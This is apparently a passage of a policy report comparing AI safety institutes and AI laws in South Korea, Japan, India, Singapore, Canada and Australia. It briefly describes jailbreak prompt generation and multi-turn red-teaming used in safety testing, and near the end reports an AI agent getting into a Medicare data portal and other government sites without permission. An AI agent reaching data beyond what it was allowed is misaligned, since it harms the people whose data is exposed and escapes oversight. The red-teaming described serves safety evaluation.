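If the score is the share of safe answers and Kakao used all 9,560 items, the standard error of the difference between Kanana and Gemma is about 0.007. Kanana's lead of 0.02 is about three times that, so it is unlikely to be luck. A bigger worry is that the grading model may score Kanana's style of answer slightly too high, which could produce the whole lead and would not be fixed by adding more test items. Kakao also helped build the test and ran it on its own products, so an independent repeat by the institute would be stronger evidence than these scores.

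The telecoms company KT and Korea University built a larger set, KSAFE-MM, for models that handle images as well as text. 서 gives its size as 14,135 samples in *KT, 한국형 AI 안전성 평가 기준 공개…전세사기·독도 이슈 반영*. One part adapts globally common risks to Korean culture. The other covers subjects specific to Korea, such as fraud involving the large deposits that many tenants pay in place of rent, and the dispute with Japan over the Dokdo islands. The team automated the process, from collecting sensitive topics to writing jailbreak prompts, then used the set to test 12 models, including Google's Gemma and Naver's HyperCLOVA X. The method also worked in Japanese, so other countries could build local tests fairly cheaply.

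Both sets mainly measure whether a model gives harmful answers. They measure little of what a determined attacker could achieve with the model's help. Testing for that requires the kind of cyber and agent evaluations that the institute has only recently begun to describe in public.

### Too much law, or too little

Korean start-ups complained that key parts of the Act were vague and could make them too cautious, according to a Reuters report relayed in Mediafax's *Coreea de Sud adoptă primele legi cuprinzătoare din lume*. A ministry spokesperson replied that the government would keep looking for ways to reduce the burden on industry. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister responsible for AI policy, conceded that the law was not perfect and said it passed "because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going".

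In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, complained more specifically that the labelling duty and the compute threshold were blunt. It wanted regulators to judge how systems perform instead of collecting paperwork. The start-ups have a fair point about vagueness, given how late the decree came. But the compute threshold has hardly burdened anyone if, as the government believed in January, no model in the world met the criteria. Judging performance would also require much more testing than the institute has shown it can do.

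Critics on the other side think the government is doing too little. In the proposed 2027 budget, the science ministry would spend 6.149 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure, 224 times as much as on safety and trust, up from 36 times in 2024. Safety spending would grow by 36% in a year, but spending on performance and infrastructure would more than double. One project to buy servers with AI chips would cost about 140 times the whole safety budget.

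Korea JoongAng Daily's *As Korea dives headfirst into AI growth, gov't barely dips toe* found that only two of the government's 533 AI projects in 2026 directly addressed AI's harms, both of them run by the media regulator. Hahn So-won, a psychology professor at Seoul National University, told the newspaper that policy seemed focused solely on developing the industry, and called for more balance. A ministry official replied that the count would be higher if it included work on safety and reliability. That is a reasonable correction to the count, but it doesn't address the complaint about the ratio of such projects to the rest.

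In September, Bae Kyung-hoon, the deputy prime minister and science minister, rejected calls to slow AI development and said Korea was in no position to do so. His ministry is instead collecting cases of harm to make its guidelines on high-impact AI more precise, according to 이 (2026), in *[단독] 안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다”*. It aims to finish in January 2027, when the grace period could end. In November, 조 (2026) reported in *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”* that the national AI strategy committee also wants other ministries to follow the AI Basic Act when they write their own laws, so that companies can better predict which rules apply to them.

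Lawmakers from both main parties and others introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. A Democratic Party bill would make companies define in advance what their AI agents may do and manage the risks of connecting them to outside systems. The most important bill for frontier models, from Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine colleagues, would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. The state could then regulate a dangerous model that the present criteria miss, but officials would need good tests to decide which models to designate. 안's summary of the bills mentions no increase in the maximum fine.

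## Japan: guidance without penalties

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 lets the government investigate AI companies and advise them, but a company that ignores the advice faces no penalty, not even a small fine like Korea's. The Japan AI Safety Institute had 31 staff in April 2026 and mostly writes testing guides for others to use. The government wants a law with penalties and a much larger institute. It has ordered the expansion, and one of its panels outlined a bill with penalties in late November.

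### An institute shared by twelve ministries

The institute opened on 14 February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a state body that works on IT skills and cybersecurity, according to the EU-Japan Centre's *Launch of AI Safety Institute*. Then-prime minister Fumio Kishida had asked for it two months earlier.

In an overview dated 1 July 2026, the institute, which calls itself J-AISI in English, lists 12 ministries and agencies and five research and technical bodies as participants (J-AISI, 2026). The economy ministry and the Digital Agency oversee the secretariat at IPA. The Cabinet Office leads a council that reviews government policy on AI safety, and the institute's director chairs a committee that reviews its projects.

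This gives the defence ministry, the police and the health ministry direct access to the institute, which should help when a test finds something in their field. No single minister has to find all the staff and money. J-AISI's annual report for 2025 contrasts the arrangement with Britain's, where one ministry brought policy and technical decisions together.

Akiko Murakami, who spent two decades at IBM Japan, has directed the institute since it opened. She is also group chief data officer at the insurer Sompo Holdings. In *AISIの活動紹介*, Murakami (村上, 2026) describes the institute's purpose as making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. As in Korea, that purpose is slightly at odds with looking for faults in companies' products.

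### From 31 people to 200

On 19 December 2025 the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told her ministers to aim for an institute of 200 people, on a par with Britain's. Her party, the Liberal Democratic Party (自民党), published its own proposal the same day, *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025). The party wanted 60 people as a first step, with staff on loan from every ministry and salaries above civil service rates. It also wanted AI developers around the world to commission the institute to test their frontier models before release.

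The Cabinet Office (内閣府) paper *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）*, dated 7 April 2026, gives the most detailed account of progress. It counted 31 staff, including people who also held posts at IPA or the research institute RIKEN, so the full-time equivalent was lower. Its roadmap raises staffing to 60 in the fiscal year ending March 2027 and to 100 by fiscal 2028. If the institute keeps to this plan, it will have half of Takaichi's 200 people by March 2029.

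Ministries were to lend the institute 13 officials by about July, bringing its staff to 44. It would then have to hire 16 specialists to reach 60. The 13 officials would not add much testing capacity. Five were to write sector guidelines and work on data quality and certification, three would work on administration, three on security, and two on foreign partners and surveys. They would also leave after a year or two.

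The institute's July overview gives no headcount. It still shows the economy ministry and the Digital Agency overseeing the secretariat. The ruling party wanted the Cabinet Office to share that job, which requires a change in the law. On 14 July the cabinet approved a revised national AI plan that again called for substantially expanding the institute, according to Jiji Press' *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan*.

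The institute's funding has grown faster than its staff. It received ¥380 million (about $2.4 million) in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024. The supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 set aside 23 times as much, ¥8.8 billion (about $55 million), to strengthen it. But supplementary budgets are one-offs, which is why the party also asked for regular grants. Part of the ¥8.8 billion also pays another state body to research the safety of robots that work alongside people, so the whole sum is not comparable with US CAISI's $10 million a year.

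The Cabinet Office claimed that Japan had far less money and far fewer people than Britain and the United States. The paper's figures support the claim about people for Britain, which had about 200 staff, 90 of them specialists. But in the same table the American centre had about 30 people, the same number as Japan's institute, and was aiming for 80. The American figure dates from 2024, so a gap may have opened since. US CAISI's clearer advantages are its testing agreements with five leading developers and the help it gets from other departments.

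### Many methods, few findings

The institute's best-known publications are a guide to what developers should check when they evaluate an AI system and a guide to red-teaming one. It updated both in fiscal 2025, according to its *AISIの活動状況（2025年度）*. The evaluation guide gained material on systems that handle images or sound as well as text, and the red-teaming guide gained detailed procedures and sample reports, based on a trial attack on a prototype. The institute also released an open-source test tool with a dataset so that companies could run the checks themselves.

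All of these are methods. The trial attack comes closest to a finding, but it targeted a prototype, so it doesn't show whether a model people use is safe. Other guides cover data quality, responding to AI incidents and the role of a chief AI officer, and have even less to do with testing frontier models.

The Cabinet Office wrote in April that the institute lacked the people and money to build evaluation tools or evaluate AI by itself. The institute had relied on the work of partner bodies and had recently begun hiring contractors, including the electronics company NEC, which helped build a tool that automatically checks for harmful output. It was not analysing models for hidden backdoors or deliberate malfunctions.

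The institute still counts as operational because it has a director, staff and published methods. It has also taken part in the Network's joint tests. Its next task is to build a test environment and use it to check how frontier models could be misused, including for help with chemical and biological weapons. According to the April paper, this testing was expected to start with new products from companies that had signed cooperation agreements.

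Anthropic signed a cooperation agreement with Japan's AI Safety Institute in October 2025. It mainly covers sharing information on evaluations, developing tools to measure what models can do, and exchanging views on where AI is heading. Access to models before release is not among the main items. In July 2026 the government still hoped to gain early access by working with developers, according to CoinGeek's *Japan bolsters AI defenses in wake of cyberattacks*, which cited The Japan Times.

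The partner bodies are doing some of the more ambitious testing work. J-AISI (2025) lists a project at the National Institute of Informatics on automated "multi-turn" red-teaming. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker spreads a dangerous request over several messages, each of which may look harmless on its own.

Another partner, the communications research institute NICT, is developing a system that tests models by continually generating new risky prompts. With a fixed question set, a developer can train a model to score well without making it any safer. One part of the system grades the model's answers for hate speech or help with crime and gives reasons for the grades. Another compares the model's statements with large numbers of web pages to find likely errors. In October 2026, NICT and two companies, Preferred Networks and Sakura Internet, announced plans to put the system into service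 in the next fiscal year (マイナビニュース's *さくらインターネット、PFN、NICTが生成AIの「能動的評価基盤」社会実装へ、変化するリスクを継続評価* (2026)).

The system has two problems. It also produces training data to correct the faults it finds, and a model trained on that data may learn to handle NICT's style of question without becoming safer in general. Preferred Networks, which is helping to build the test, has its own language model to sell. It develops that model with NICT's research and will build it into the system. The partners plan to study how to keep the results valid, and an outside check by the institute would help.

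### What the AI Promotion Act requires

Parliament passed the Act in May 2025, mainly to promote AI. The Act created an AI Strategic Headquarters, chaired by the prime minister, and requires the government to adopt an AI Basic Plan setting its overall policy on AI research and use. The government adopted the first plan in December 2025 and revised it seven months later, after more capable models such as Claude Mythos had raised fears of cyber-attacks.

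Companies must cooperate with the government's AI policies, according to Murakami's summary of the Act in *2026年度以降の活動の方向性について* (村上, 2026). The government may gather information, analyse cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and interests, and give companies guidance and advice. Despite the duty to cooperate, AI providers can in practice choose whether to answer the government's questions, as Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026) explains, drawing on the website Startup Fortune.

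The Cabinet Office wants the institute to give technical support to the investigations, which come under Article 16. Its examples are deepfakes, breaches of intellectual property, and discrimination in schools and hiring, all harms that have already happened. A new model that could help hackers but has not yet done so is a less obvious subject for investigation.

For Japan's institute, the answer to all four questions on binding force is no. It was created on a prime minister's instruction and has no statute of its own. Developers do not have to give it information or access, and it cannot act on its findings or penalise anyone. The government as a whole has slightly more power, since it has a statute and companies have a duty to cooperate. But it can respond to what it finds only with guidance and advice, neither of which is backed by penalties.

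### Why companies might follow guidance anyway

A law without penalties can still work if companies have other reasons to follow official guidance. The usual ones are reputation, government contracts and the laws that already govern particular industries.

Reputation matters most to a company that wants to grow in Japan. On the day Anthropic signed its agreement with the institute, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, visited Takaichi, who thanked him for the cooperation and said she hoped for more investment. A company in that position would be unlikely to ignore a letter from her office. The government is also becoming a large customer, with plans to let more than 100,000 officials use its own AI system, Gennai, from May 2026. This gives suppliers that want its business a reason to follow the guidelines. Existing laws, such as those on copyright and personal data, still apply when someone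 uses AI.

This approach lets officials update their guidance without waiting for parliament, and it spares small companies paperwork. But these incentives, like Korea's small fine, are weakest when complying would delay a launch. Officials can't use government contracts to influence a company that doesn't want such contracts, and industry laws mostly apply too late for pre-deployment evaluation.

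The government's experience counts at least partly against the theory. According to Infobae, the government acknowledged in its draft bill of November 2026 that some providers had not cooperated with its inquiries. The article doesn't identify the companies or the requests, so the cases could range from an unanswered questionnaire to a serious refusal. A government seeking stronger powers also has reason to emphasize such cases. Still, if some providers can ignore inquiries without consequence, the guidance works only on those that want to cooperate, which are probably not the ones officials worry about most.

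### The bill to add penalties

On 9 November Takaichi told a meeting hosted by France that the loss of control of frontier AI and its use in cyber-attacks had become security problems, and that Japan was reviewing the AI Promotion Act. But her government did not join the meeting's joint document on AI safety. The chief cabinet secretary said it was too early to settle on a particular approach, according to ASCII.jp.

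Anthropic, OpenAI's Japanese arm and the telecoms company NTT gave their views to a Japanese government working group on 11 November, according to a Mainichi newspaper report relayed by the Korean broadcaster SBS. A government panel outlined the bill on 27 November, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*.

The new duties would apply only to high-performance services that could cause widespread harm, including foreign ones with enough users in Japan. Providers would have to block answers that help with cyber-attacks or weapons of mass destruction, and tell the government about serious harm or a concrete risk of it. The reporting deadline has not been set, but the draft mentions California's 15 days and the 72 hours in New York and Illinois as models.

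If a company fell short, the government would first recommend a correction. If the company ignored the recommendation without good reason, the government could order it to comply. Only a company that disobeyed the order, or refused a request for a report, would face a penalty. Akihisa Shiozaki, a vice-minister responsible for AI, said the aim was to ensure the authorities could get the information they needed in an emergency, according to VOV's *Nhật Bản thúc đẩy sửa đổi Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*.

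The newspaper Nikkei reported fines of up to ¥100 million (about $627,000), but the draft gives no figure. That maximum would be about 31 times Korea's, but equal to only 33 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year.

The bill's threshold for users in Japan could also exempt some of the most dangerous models. The bill would probably not have covered Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic at first restricted to American organisations, even though someone who obtained such a model could use it to attack Japanese companies from anywhere. None of the reported duties would require a developer to submit a model for testing before release.

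The government plans to hold a public consultation and submit the bill to parliament in 2027. The draft leaves open whether officials should be able to inspect companies' premises. The institute could do the technical work for the investigations, which would require the testing skills that the Cabinet Office found missing in April.

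## India: an institute spread across universities

India's electronics and IT ministry, MeitY, announced an AI safety institute in January 2025, but officials were still considering one in autumn 2026, according to NDTV's *AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute*. The government has funded 13 research projects, mostly on bias, privacy and deepfakes, for the institute to build on. None clearly tests whether a model could help someone carry out an attack.

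### A hub without a known director

The institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme that also pays for computing power, Indian AI models and training courses. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) described a "hub and spoke" design, in which a central team works with universities, research institutes and companies that take on individual projects.

In May 2025 IndiaAI, the mission's executive arm, invited organisations to apply as partners. Each partner would set up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell", and the hub would divide the work among the cells according to their expertise. One university might study voice deepfakes while another checked medical AI for bias. IndiaAI extended the deadline by a month, to 9 July 2025, but does not appear to have named the partners it chose. Its call for partners gives no budget or headcount for the institute.

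This design lets the government use researchers who already have jobs and laboratories, so it doesn't have to compete with AI companies' salaries. But it suits slow research better than pre-deployment evaluation. A developer with an unreleased model would have to trust every cell that handled it, and some cells might belong to its competitors, since companies can apply too. The hub would also have to combine the cells' results before the release date.

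The hub itself was short of staff. In May 2026, 16 months after the announcement, Digital India Corporation advertised for a director on a contract basis (*Director*, 2026). The director's duties include recruiting a team, setting up the partnerships, overseeing model evaluations and red-teaming, and "finalisation of its scope of work". The government does not appear to have announced an appointment since applications closed on 2 June.

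Official accounts conflict on whether the institute has been set up. In March, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) reported that it "is working to build AI safety, security, and trust". *Safe & Trusted AI Pillar under IndiaAI Mission Strengthens Citizen Trust* (Ease My Prep, 2026), a digest for exam candidates, says a government release in July described the institute as already set up. But *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (Ayush, 2026) reports that on 7 October the mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, described its formal constitution as still to come.

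Shrivastava's account is more recent, and he helps run the programme. The government may have counted the plan and its research projects as an institute. The institute isn't operational by this report's definition, because it has no publicly named director or staff and has published no test or test method of its own.

### Guidelines first, then talk of a law

MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines*, released on 5 November 2025, assign the institute technical validation and safety research. The law firm JSA lists risk assessment, safety testing and draft standards among the institute's tasks. The guidelines also recommend an AI Governance Group to coordinate ministries and regulators, and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee to advise that group.

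In January 2026 the government's Principal Scientific Adviser added some detail in a white paper. According to Zee News' *India proposes Techno-Legal framework for AI governance to balance innovation and risk*, the institute would be the main centre for testing AI systems and would write risk assessments and compliance reviews for policymakers. The paper also proposed a national database of AI incidents reported by companies, public bodies, researchers and civil society groups.

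Under that plan, the scientific adviser would have chaired the governance group. The government formed it in April 2026 as the AI Governance and Economic Group, but with the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, as chair, according to The Manufacturing Frontier's *Government Constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group*. His ministry runs the programme that funds Indian AI models, so he both promotes the industry and leads the coordination of its oversight. The group and the expert committee now exist without the institute that should supply them with test results.

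Amal Mohanty, one of the guidelines' lead authors, told DW that India wanted a "balanced, agile and flexible approach" rather than a detailed law like the EU's AI Act. The guidelines rely on existing laws to deal with problems such as deepfakes and unauthorised use of data. The government's summary, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), describes the policy as putting innovation ahead of restraint. Like Japan's guidance, the guidelines can be revised quickly and spare small companies paperwork. Critics replied that existing laws left gaps, particularly over autonomous agents and who is accountable for them.

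The government has since moved closer to the critics' position. In December 2025 MeitY's top civil servant said that no dedicated AI law was planned. In October 2026 Vaishnaw said the risks had "crossed a threshold" and called for such a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law*. He wanted people to keep control of AI agents and be able to stop them, but did not say who would regulate AI or what the penalties would be.

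Press reports since then disagree about how far the work has got. NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch* reported in November that a draft law was in its final stages and that officials were weighing separate safety requirements for the most powerful models. But officials cited by NDTV said that a consultation paper was still under internal review and that drafting would begin only after ministries and the public had commented. In Hindustan Times' *As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach*, a ministry official preferred to let each industry's regulator go ahead, because the same rules affect industries differently.

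All three reports rely on unnamed sources, so compulsory testing before launch is only a possibility. If India adopted it, the government would need somebody to run the tests, or at least to check tests run by the developers.

### The laws that already apply

The institute has no statute and no power over developers, so the answer to all four questions on binding force is no, as in Japan. In December 2024 an opposition MP, Derek O'Brien, asked whether the government saw the institute as an adviser rather than a regulator. The written reply, MeitY's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), covered other matters, including 27 planned training laboratories, but did not answer his question. Plans published since then describe an advisory role.

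Other authorities do have binding powers. The Information Technology Act and the rules under it put duties on online platforms, and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act governs the use of personal data, which can include data used to train a model. Several regulators have added rules for their own industries or proposed them. Mint's *AI governance* (2026) and NDTV describe these, among others:

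| Measure | Whom it covers | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Technology Rules | Online platforms | Prompt removal of deepfakes, and extra checks on AI-generated content | Amended February 2026 |
| E-commerce consumer rules | Online shopping services | Duties on algorithmic rankings and misleading search results | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Securities regulator's AI disclosure rule | Investment advisers | Telling clients how far they use AI | Issued in 2026 |
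| Telecom regulator's AI guidelines | Telecom companies | Risk assessment and reports of serious AI failures | Draft, October 2026 |
| Central bank's guidelines | Financial firms | Management of the risks of the models they use | Draft, June 2026 |

Most of these measures apply to companies that use AI or distribute its output. Some may cover a foreign developer that offers a chatbot to Indian consumers or handles their personal data. But none gives Indian officials the right to test a model before release.

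They could still influence developers indirectly. The telecom regulator's draft would make Airtel or Jio responsible for AI bought from a vendor, so the company would have good reason to demand test results before signing a contract. This would work better if an independent institute could check the results.

NS Nappinai, a Supreme Court lawyer, told NDTV that the platform rules can't be a permanent solution and that regulation must reach anyone who uses AI. Kazim Rizvi of The Dialogue, a think tank, thought India was right to take its time and let regulators respond to problems they had seen. His approach makes sense for investment advice, where a regulator can correct a bad practice after a few complaints, but much less sense for a model that helps someone attack a power station, because regulators would respond only after the attack.

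### Thirteen projects

The research projects give the best idea of what the institute would work on. MeitY's 2024 reply lists the first eight, most of them led by universities:

- The Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Jodhpur is studying "machine unlearning", which tries to remove particular information from a trained model without training it again from scratch.
- IIT Roorkee is generating artificial data to correct bias in datasets, and the National Institute of Technology in Raipur is working on bias in health care systems.
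- IIT Delhi and its partners are developing ways to train models without exposing personal data. A separate team is building tools to measure fairness.
- Civic Data Labs is building ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit that lets a wider group of people take part in auditing an algorithm.
- The other two projects cover AI for security work that can explain its decisions, and a framework for assessing the risks and transparency of large language models.

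A second round drew more than 400 proposals, and a committee chose five, according to Press Information Bureau (2025). At least three of the five are about deepfakes. IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras are building a detection system called Saakshya, and IIT Kharagpur is working on detecting faked voices in real time.

The project list matches the institute's stated priorities on bias, privacy and deepfakes. The institute's mandate also calls for tools suited to India, and the advertisement for a director mentions the country's linguistic context, but none of the first eight project titles mentions a language.

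None of the 13 projects is clearly a test of dangerous capabilities. Business Standard's *Govt to support 20 indigenous sovereign AI models under IndiaAI Mission* lists "generative AI security" among their themes. Work on that theme could involve attacking a model's safeguards, but it would not measure what a criminal could do once the safeguards had failed. The unlearning project might one day help remove dangerous knowledge from a model, but researchers would need a capability test to check whether the removal had worked.

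In June 2025 the mission planned to release four tools by the end of the year, according to Elets eGov's *India to roll out four responsible AI solutions on AIKosh this September* (2025). In October 2026 Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". Vatsa could be right even if all four tools came out on time, because a tool for reducing bias is different from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models.

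The institute can probably get enough computing power to test models, but it is much less clear who would run the tests. The mission had more than 45,000 specialised AI chips in its shared pool by June 2026, and by July it had allocated 9.3 million chip-hours to 237 projects. The full pool could supply that many hours in about nine days, so the institute should be able to get the chips it needs unless other users occupy nearly all of them.

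### The summit and the Network

The India AI Impact Summit of February 2026 had little visible effect on the institute. The summit produced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments and a guidance note on AI governance, according to SuperKalam (2026), another exam-preparation site. But three months later, the institute still needed a director to settle its scope and hire its staff. The summit may have led to the advertisement, though the government has not linked the two.

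India is also absent from the Network's published list of ten members. The government does not appear to have given a reason or, since July 2026, announced any plan to join. India is absent partly because it was not one of the ten countries that agreed with the EU at the 2024 Seoul summit to build a network of institutes. It did take part in a broader ministerial statement there, as the Carnegie Endowment recorded.

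The lack of a working institute can't be the whole explanation, because Canada joined that agreement before it had one. India may prefer a forum with more countries. In July 2026 its junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, told a meeting in Geneva that the global dialogue on AI must take place at the United Nations, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). That preference needn't keep India out of the Network, since the UN negotiates principles while the Network works on testing methods. The scientific adviser's white paper said the institute was expected to work with its counterparts abroad.

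### What should India test?

India has no developer to rival OpenAI or Anthropic, so its institute could concentrate on systems Indians already use. Before the government announced the institute, Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute* argued that it should look for harms specific to India's social, linguistic and cultural conditions. British and American testers have little reason to check whether a medical chatbot gives sound advice in Tamil, but an Indian tester can do so through the public version, without a special agreement with the developer.

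Universities across the country would be useful for testing models in India's many languages because they have people who speak them. The constitution lists 22 languages. If testers put 1,000 dangerous requests to a model in each, they would have 22,000 answers to grade. At a minute per answer, grading would take about nine weeks of full-time work, which would probably have to be split among several people because one person is unlikely to read all 22 languages.

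A much smaller test could miss a real problem. Suppose a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests in English but only 90% in Tamil. With 100 requests in each language, the gap is about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 requests in each language, it is more than four times its standard error.

The government could also test the 20 Indian models that the mission supports, and make testing a condition of funding. But the mission would then be judging models it had paid for and wanted to succeed, much like Korea's science ministry.

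The argument for also testing imported frontier models is that their dangers don't depend on where their developers are based. In Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, Rudra Chaudhuri of the Global Innovation Square, an initiative linked to an Indian think tank, points out that the armed forces are considering AI for everything from payroll to targeting, and argues that they should not rely on the seller's own tests. He also warns that India will have little say over international standards without evidence of its own. His comparison of the institute with India's space agency is a stretch, but his point about evidence is sound. Britain's influence in this field owes a good deal to its test results.

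Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of a Paris-based AI safety group, sees a business opportunity for India. He said in Business Standard's *AI safety frameworks must keep pace with rapid advances in LLM tools* that the country could become a testing ground for frontier models, as it had for generic drugs. But a generic drug maker works from a known formula, whereas an AI tester needs access to the model, and a developer can refuse to hand over an unreleased one, as UK AISI discovered in September. India's huge market gives it bargaining power, but developers have less reason to share a model with an institute that has no track record.

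India could build that record by testing open-weight models with UK AISI's free Inspect software. The university cells could handle the language tests, but dangerous cyber and biological work would be safer in one secure facility at the hub. The lack of a director and staff is therefore a more serious problem than the lack of partners.

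## Singapore, Canada, Australia, France and Kenya: five smaller designs

Unlike India, these five countries belong to the Network, but none appears to have given an institute legal power over AI developers. Most saved money by building on organisations they already had. Australia has gone furthest towards compulsory testing, after an OpenAI agent got into a government health website there in June 2026.

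### Singapore: languages, agents and everyday applications

Singapore's government designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute in 2024 and paired it with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which Singapore AISI describes as a statutory board. IMDA is therefore established by law, while the institute seems to have no legal basis beyond its designation.

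The Digital Trust Centre says it has had a grant of S$50 million since October 2022. If the money has to last five years, that is S$10 million a year, shared between the institute and the centre's other research. The institute's staff are hard to count because part of its job is to bring together researchers from across the country. They work on testing, safer model design, policy and "content assurance", which includes ways to check where a text or picture came from.

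The institute's best-known tests cover languages and AI agents, and it has led joint exercises in the Network on both. Language is an obvious subject for Singapore, which has four official languages (English, Malay, Mandarin and Tamil). The institute also shares credit with Korea for the June 2026 report on agents that leaked sensitive data.

Singapore has also put more work than most into testing applications, the products that a bank or an employer builds on somebody else's model. In its guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points newcomers to two Singaporean tools. Moonshot is a testing program that comes with many public benchmarks installed, and IMDA's starter kit explains how to test applications for safety and reliability.

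The guide's example is a hiring application. Suppose an employer uses one to sort 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 are strong. If it shortlists 150 people, including 90 of the strong ones, its recall is 90% (90 of the 100 strong applicants are shortlisted) and its precision is 60% (90 of the 150 people shortlisted are strong). A stricter version might shortlist 60 people, 54 of them strong, which raises precision to 90% but cuts recall to 54%. Which version is better depends on whether the employer thinks it is worse to miss strong applicants or to shortlist weak ones. A general test of the underlying model would not measure either figure.

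The institute appears to have no right to demand a model. IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* describes plans to cooperate with other institutes on research, shared methods and training, but these put no duty on developers. The lack of this right matters less for testing applications, since their owners are often local companies with their own reasons to want a test. But a good result for a hiring tool is very little evidence about whether the underlying model could help a hacker.

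### Canada: government projects and research grants

Canada launched its institute, CAISI, inside the federal industry department in November 2024. The American centre adopted the same initials seven months later.

The April 2024 budget gave the Canadian AI Safety Institute C$50 million over five years. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What might the Canadian AI Safety Institute look like?*, that budget pledged C$2.4 billion for AI, so the safety institute received about 2% of the total.

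Canada divides its institute's work between two organisations. The National Research Council, a federal research agency, carries out projects the government requests. CIFAR, a research organisation that also helps run Canada's national AI strategy, funds independent researchers to study AI safety.

Like India's university cells, the grants bring in researchers without the cost of hiring them, but suit slow research better than urgent tests. They also make the institute's headcount misleading, because university employees do much of the work. A government that needs to know within days whether a new model is dangerous would have to rely on the Research Council's half of the institute or on another country's results.

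In 2024 the Schwartz Reisman Institute, a research centre at the University of Toronto, considered how Canada's new safety institute might get companies to cooperate. It noted that Canada had no legislation to force them. The proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act might have provided a legal basis for doing so, but the bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

The centre suggested offering companies incentives to take part in evaluations, perhaps by adapting a British grant programme. That might work for a start-up, but a budget of C$10 million a year is unlikely to fund incentives large enough to change the plans of a company that spends billions of dollars on computing power.

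The centre also suggested two kinds of legal power. A power to approve models before they went on sale would require the institute to examine every model the law covered, and a shortage of testers would delay releases. A power to compel access would let it pick the few models that worried it most, which suits an institute the size of Canada's much better. The centre also recommended partnerships with other departments and with the Standards Council of Canada, partly because federal departments are bad at sharing data with one another. The partnerships need no new law and would probably have been the easiest of its ideas to carry out.

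### Australia: a branch of the industry department

Tim Ayres, Australia's industry minister, announced an AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025 with A$29.9 million, according to the blog hey.paris. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' ministerial briefings, *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), put the sum at A$29.8 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year. The institute is to receive A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30.

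The department's briefing of February 2026 said the institute had no statutory powers and ruled out any role in compliance or enforcement. When the institute was announced, however, Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, had reported that it would ensure AI companies complied with Australian law. The institute is a branch of the department, so a minister could close it without asking Parliament.

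The branch has four teams, only one of which tests models:

- Emerging AI Risks tracks new capabilities and the harms that AI has already caused.
- Technical AI Safety Evaluation runs tests and does related research.
- AI Risk Advisory advises agencies and regulators, and deals with outside experts and the intelligence agencies.
- AI Regulatory Engagement handles requests from the rest of government and follows what regulators do about the risks.

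If each employee cost A$200,000 a year including overheads, the budget would pay for about 37 people and leave nothing for computing power. The testing team is therefore likely to be small, perhaps ten people.

The department had planned to begin testing frontier models by 30 April 2026. The institute became operational on 2 June, according to Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*. Its first general manager, Kate Conroy, had started in May. ABC News (2026) described her as a philosopher and an air force reservist.

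In July Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, warned that powerful models were already cheating and deceiving, and called the institute "a national testing capability". Weatherall (2026), in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*, replied that Australia needed to be more ambitious. By then an AI agent had already got into a government website without the federal government knowing.

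### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI first told the Australian government in September, when it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The news took nine days to reach the AI Safety Institute, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which drew on documents tabled in Parliament.

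OpenAI's agents had reached data on at least five federal and state government websites, some of it not public. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, flew to Australia to give evidence to a parliamentary inquiry in October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that he said the company had waited because it wanted more facts. Kwon conceded that it should have told those affected much sooner, and agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach if OpenAI had not sent the email.

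The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct consequences minor, and Kwon said the breach was not very sophisticated. Politicians were alarmed instead by the three months of silence and by how little the government could have done to end it. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had found no such cases involving Australian government websites, but the government again had to rely on the company's word.

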